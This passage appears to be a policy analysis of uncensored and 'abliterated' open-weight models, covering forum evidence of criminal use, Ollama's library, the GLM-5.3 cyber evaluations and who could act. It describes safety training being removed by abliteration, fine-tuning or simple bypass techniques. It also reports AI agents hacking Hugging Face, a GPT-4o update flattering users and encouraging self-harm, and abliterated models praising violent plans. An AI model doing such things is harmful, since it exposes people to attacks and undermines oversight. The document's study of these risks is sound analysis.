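*Consiglieres in the Shadow* has the most systematic evidence of criminal use. Its headline numbers should be read with caution, because the study counts any model without adequate safeguards as uncensored. Its most downloaded "uncensored" model, with almost 20 million downloads, is Mistral's original, unaltered 7-billion-weight base model, which never had safeguards.

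The researchers collected 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found 32 that involved uncensored models. About 20 promoted applications for purposes such as writing malware, hacking and erotic role-play. In the others, experienced users explained how to build a free substitute for the criminal chatbots sold on such forums. The listings show that some criminals or would-be criminals are interested in these models, but not how many succeeded in committing a crime with one or whether they could have done so without it.

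The study also found 52 commercial websites and apps that ran on uncensored models. Sexual role-play was the most common service, offered by 37 of them, while 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. The researchers had searched AI directories for services advertised as uncensored, so these proportions describe that market and not users in general. One of the role-play services, Muah.AI, had over 14,000 active users and ran partly on two Dolphin models under other names. After reporters found prompts on it describing child sexual abuse, it introduced rules, and users looked for ways around them.

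Services like these run the models on their own servers, unlike a person using Ollama at home. The evidence on private use is mostly anecdotal. WYSU reports that several people on X said they had used abliterated models to make pornography. On a cybercrime forum, someone who wanted an AI for scam calls was advised to try Heretic. The Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on a building. Nobody seems to have confirmed the claim or identified the model.

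There is just as little evidence of legitimate use. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that models without safeguards help with cybersecurity research and with catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a counterterrorism centre in Nebraska, said that police might use one to simulate a possible terrorist attack. Neither indicated how common these uses are. The many users who want a chatbot that doesn't lecture them, or one that will write a violent scene in a novel, would leave even less evidence, because they have no reason to publish a project or post on a forum.

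## The argument over ease of access

Critics of uncensored models argue roughly as follows. Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards. A library such as Ollama's then passes the altered model on to people who couldn't have altered it themselves, and some of them do harm they otherwise wouldn't have done. So the companies that host these models, or the developers who release the weights, should do something about it.

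Hardly anyone applies the whole argument to Ollama. Cisco Talos, the threat-research group of the networking company Cisco, named Ollama in 2025 as an easy source of uncensored models but didn't ask it to change anything. The researchers at SentinelOne, the company behind SentinelLABS, studied Ollama installations, but they worry more about exposed machines than about the library. In Stokel-Walker's article, the computer scientist Alan Woodward and George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, talk about Hugging Face or open weights in general.

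### Whether safeguards can last

Few people dispute that safeguards on open weights can be removed. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough further training can undo the safeguards on any model, so developers can only hope to make removal laborious.

They add that a developer can't take back a release. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It couldn't do the same with gpt-oss, its open-weight release, because people have already downloaded copies.

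Opponents of restrictions accept much of this but disagree mostly about the consequences. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) grants that attackers can make an open model more useful to them than a closed one by removing its safety training and training it further, but argues that restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers.

### What a library adds

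Cisco Talos described uncensored models as "quite easy to find", giving Llama 2 Uncensored on Ollama as its example and including a phishing email the model had written. Politicians have made the same complaint more broadly. In April 2026, a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska showed abliterated models to members of the US House of Representatives. One of them, Andy Ogles, said afterwards that it was frightening "how readily available" such software was on "kind of the black market". WYSU points out that Hugging Face and GitHub aren't black markets, but if anything that helps Ogles' case, since anyone can find the models on well-known public websites.

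But altering a model has also become easier. Noam Schwartz of the security company Alice told NPR that it used to take a senior data scientist, whereas now anyone with an internet connection and a $400 laptop could do it. Schwartz meant this as a warning, but it also suggests that a ready-made copy saves people less effort than it once did.

Still, most people will never run such a tool. With a library, only one person has to run it, and everyone else can download the result. The 10a Labs finding that 43% of applications built on uncensored models mention Ollama is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. A library does seem to widen access, even if the new tools now account for much of the increase.

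A model that is easy to download may still be hard to run. Cisco Talos notes that larger models generally give better results but need more powerful hardware, so someone with an ordinary laptop is limited to a small one. Paid services remove that limit, and their customers don't need Ollama. According to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), an American startup called Abliteration has launched a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed, for use in security testing. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, objected that US companies were selling dangerous capabilities without any oversight.

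The exposed machines that SentinelLABS found give attackers another way around the hardware limit. According to a January 2026 Reuters report carried by Carrier Management, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne compared this spare capacity to an iceberg that the industry was ignoring. The researchers could read the system prompts of about a quarter of the models they observed, and judged that 7.5% of those could enable harmful activity. Ordinary models can also run with harmful prompts, so this figure doesn't measure how many models were uncensored. Ollama did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

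### Whether people do more harm

It is much harder to show marginal risk, the harm people do with these models that they wouldn't have done otherwise. Finding an uncensored model on a criminal's computer doesn't establish it, since the criminal might have committed the same crime without the model.

Defenders of open weights point out that skilled attackers can remove safeguards themselves and that unskilled ones can often trick a mainstream chatbot into helping. Cisco Talos, which doesn't defend uncensored models, provides some evidence for this, reporting that many criminals prefer to abuse mainstream models, partly because good uncensored ones need expensive hardware and sellers of purpose-built criminal chatbots are often frauds. When Talos tried to access one such chatbot, FraudGPT, the seller provided a login that didn't work and then asked for cryptocurrency to fix it. Talos concluded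 that AI is a "force multiplier" for familiar attacks and doesn't necessarily give criminals new kinds of weapon.

Woodward answers that mass distribution is different, and that knowing an expert can alter a model is little help in predicting what happens when anybody can download one. This is a good reply up to a point, because there must be people who want to do harm but lack the skill or patience to get round a refusal. Nobody seems to know how many there are, or how much a model small enough for their computers would help them. It would probably be only a modest help with phishing emails, since people wrote plenty of them before chatbots existed.

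Andy Arditi led the research behind abliteration. In their 2024 paper, Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their method made safeguards slightly easier to remove, but they didn't think it substantially changed the risk of releasing open weights, because further training could already remove them. By November 2026, when Stokel-Walker asked about abliterated models, Arditi felt "a bit torn". The two positions are compatible, because the 2024 judgment was about adding one more method to those that existed, when the models were weaker and nobody had yet published thousands of abliterated ones.

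Comparisons with existing information also leave out one kind of harm. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at the Nebraska centre, told NPR that the most worrying thing about some abliterated models was their cheerful encouragement of people who proposed violence. Hunter imagined the models leading someone with no other social contact further towards violence. A search engine may return the same facts about explosives, but it doesn't praise the user's plan. Some parents have accused mainstream chatbots, too, of encouraging their children to harm themselves. Hunter's concern is plausible, but it is based on the models' responses, not on a known case in which they drove someone to violence.

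### GLM-5.3 and the attacks of autumn 2026

Much of the case for low marginal risk depends on open models being weaker than closed ones, and the gap has been shrinking. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that the best open-weight model it had tested, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, trailed the best closed models at hacking by four to seven months. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

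In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested the model for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own models with their safeguards on. Stokel-Walker reports that in separate tests, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request once its safeguards were removed.

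Anthropic also tested whether GLM-5.3 could turn known flaws in web browsers into working attacks. It succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). In April, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview risky enough to restrict it to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months later, GLM-5.3 was nearly as good at producing browser attacks, and anyone could download it.

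Anthropic sells closed models and so has a commercial interest in this conclusion. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had also called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in its own assessment, published 12 days earlier. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that the same abilities help people who defend computer systems.

These results weaken the defenders' claim that attackers can get the same help from mainstream models, since the techniques that worked on GLM-5.3 failed on Claude. But they also weaken the case against hosting abliterated copies, because a copy without safeguards adds fairly little if simple techniques usually get past the original's. Z.ai's decision to publish the weights mattered much more than anything a host did afterwards. Models this capable are usually far too large for a home computer, so the tests provide little evidence about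 the smaller models most people run with Ollama.

Tests also don't show what attackers do in practice. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August that open models with strong hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this warning with a July evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, by the American and British institutes. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of 41 tasks, while the best closed models averaged 20 with their safeguards off. That was reassuring about Kimi K3, but the evaluation took place the month before GLM-5.3 came out.

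Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who has long defended open models, has publicly reconsidered their cyber risks. In June, Lambert and Xu (2026) wrote in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* that open source was "safe, secure" and good for economic growth. On October 6, Lambert noted that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release, and thought this weakened the case for a ban. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) described "Black October", a run of serious software vulnerabilities later that month, as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise, but also took the strain on emergency security teams as a sign that the system was working. We can't tell from a wave of newly disclosed flaws which models people used to find them, and defenders look for flaws too.

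The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) provided more direct evidence on November 24. It reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). The attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The NCSC said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of those it had seen.

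Both sides can cite these findings. The resold access suggests that some attackers would manage without open models, and the preventable attacks suggest that better security would do more good than restrictions on models. But ordinary attacks still do harm, and if open models make them cheaper and therefore more common, that increase is marginal risk. "Cheap open models" also includes unaltered models, and the reported findings aren't specific to uncensored models or Ollama, so they support concern about capable open weights much more than about Ollama's library.

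### What refusals cost

Even if uncensored models do some harm, their defenders think refusals do harm too. Hartford made the best-known version of this case in a 2023 post, arguing that a person's computer should do what its owner wants, as a car or a toaster does, and that a model running on it shouldn't decide which questions to answer. Hartford also argues that people differ in their politics, religion and culture, so one company's values shouldn't govern every model, and that refusals obstruct legitimate work such as writing a novel with evil characters. Hartford's technical reason is that someone who wants to build a model with different values needs to start with one that doesn't already have OpenAI's.

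In the post, Hartford accepts that public chatbots should resist dangerous questions and calls OpenAI's safeguards pretty good for general purposes, but objects to having no alternative.

The argument from ownership is strongest for what people do in private. It is weaker when the harm falls on someone else. Car owners, for example, still have to obey traffic laws. The argument also doesn't oblige anyone to distribute uncensored models, so Ollama may decline to host an altered model even if the person who made it had every right to do so at home.

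The argument that people hold different values is harder to answer. DeepSeek-R1 refuses to discuss subjects that are sensitive in China, which shows that refusals can serve a government's interests as well as users' safety. But people who disagree about politics or religion may still agree that a model shouldn't help someone poison a neighbour. Hartford's argument supports letting people choose their safeguards more clearly than it supports having none.

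Ollama's August 2023 post makes a narrower case, mostly by example. It compares Meta's Llama 2 with the uncensored version on five questions, including those about spicy mayonnaise and the Bible. Llama 2 also declined to say who made Rose promise never to let go in the film *Titanic*, citing people's privacy, and wouldn't predict the winner of a boxing match between Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. The uncensored model answered all five, although it got the one about Tylenol wrong. The post ends with a one-line disclaimer that uncensored models "carry their own risk" and that people should use them accordingly.

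These refusals are silly, and people understandably wanted an alternative, but better refusal training could have fixed all five. None of the five questions was a request for help with something clearly harmful, so the post doesn't show how the uncensored model would respond to a dangerous request.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the abliteration tool Heretic, says that removing refusals "turns a model into an answering machine". Weidmann compares AI to a search engine and says criminals use it because it's a tool, but also told NPR that if only the powerful had unrestricted models, this would "lock in power structures forever". These claims are somewhat at odds, since a model no more consequential than an answering machine would hardly entrench anyone's power, and one powerful enough to do so would give critics more reason to worry about who downloads it. Still, an ordinary tool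 can have powerful effects, and Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, calls the concern about concentration of power the clearest argument for open models.

Security testers have the most concrete need for uncensored models, since a model that refuses to discuss attacks isn't much use to them. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used an open model to analyse the attack because its questions had triggered the closed models' security filters. The article doesn't say that the open model was uncensored, so the case is better evidence for open weights than for removing refusals.

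According to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, some security companies find models without refusals valuable for advanced testing, while others would rather fine-tune existing ones. Companies could also get less restricted models through a service that verifies who they are. Hobbyists and independent researchers would find that harder, so a public library suits them better.

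### Who could act

Developers have the most influence, because they act before anyone has a copy. They can test a model for dangerous abilities, release it in stages or keep the weights private. Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Center on AI Governance, told Reuters that responsibility for an open model is shared once it's released. Adams thinks laboratories have a duty to anticipate foreseeable harms, document the risks and provide tools to reduce them, though they aren't to blame for every misuse.

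Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters in August that Z.ai had delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by about two weeks for security checks and stronger safeguards, and planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed Z.ai was the first Chinese laboratory to justify such a delay on safety grounds. Anthropic's tests suggest that the added safeguards achieved little.

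Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, so that an altered copy has less to reveal. Casper and colleagues find that this works best when developers remove training data for a whole scientific field, and does little for simpler tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. They consider hacking an open question because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

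The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). Abliteration can't restore knowledge that a model never learned, so this kind of limit should be harder to remove than refusal training. But the reduction was small, and the released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, which had scored 33%.

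Uploaders know what they changed, at least in principle, and could describe it accurately, test the result and keep some limits. The startup Abliteration says its model won't write sexual material about children or text about self-harm, which shows that a developer can remove some refusals and keep others. SC Media reports that the company hadn't yet introduced robust identity checks. A volunteer uploader has even less reason to add them, and Casper and colleagues warn that when many people have handled a model, it becomes hard to say who is accountable for the harm.

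Hosts can decide how easy an altered model is to find, though they can't undo its release. Ollama could remove uncensored models from its official library, put warnings on their pages, add a way to report them, or ban those whose makers advertise them for crime. Such a ban would be the easiest option to justify because it would target a stated purpose rather than a lack of refusals, and so wouldn't affect a novelist's chatbot. But an uploader could evade the ban by writing a blander description, and Hugging Face's uneven removals show how hard even a written rule is to apply. Copies would also survive elsewhere. Weidmann is already working to keep Heretic available if sites such as Hugging Face take down abliterated models.

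That makes it unrealistic to expect a host to stop a determined person. A host might still deter a casual one, and Woodward's point about mass distribution mainly concerns casual users. Ollama also chose to list and recommend the models in its official library, so it has more responsibility for them than for those in user namespaces.

According to 商傳媒, as of September 2026 no federal policy in the United States required developers to build particular safeguards into their models, and the government's voluntary programme of safety checks before release didn't cover open models.

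Users are responsible for what they do with a model, and both Hartford and Ollama's terms put most of the burden on them. This is fair to the many people who do nothing wrong, but it's a limited safeguard because the police usually can't act until someone has planned or committed a crime.
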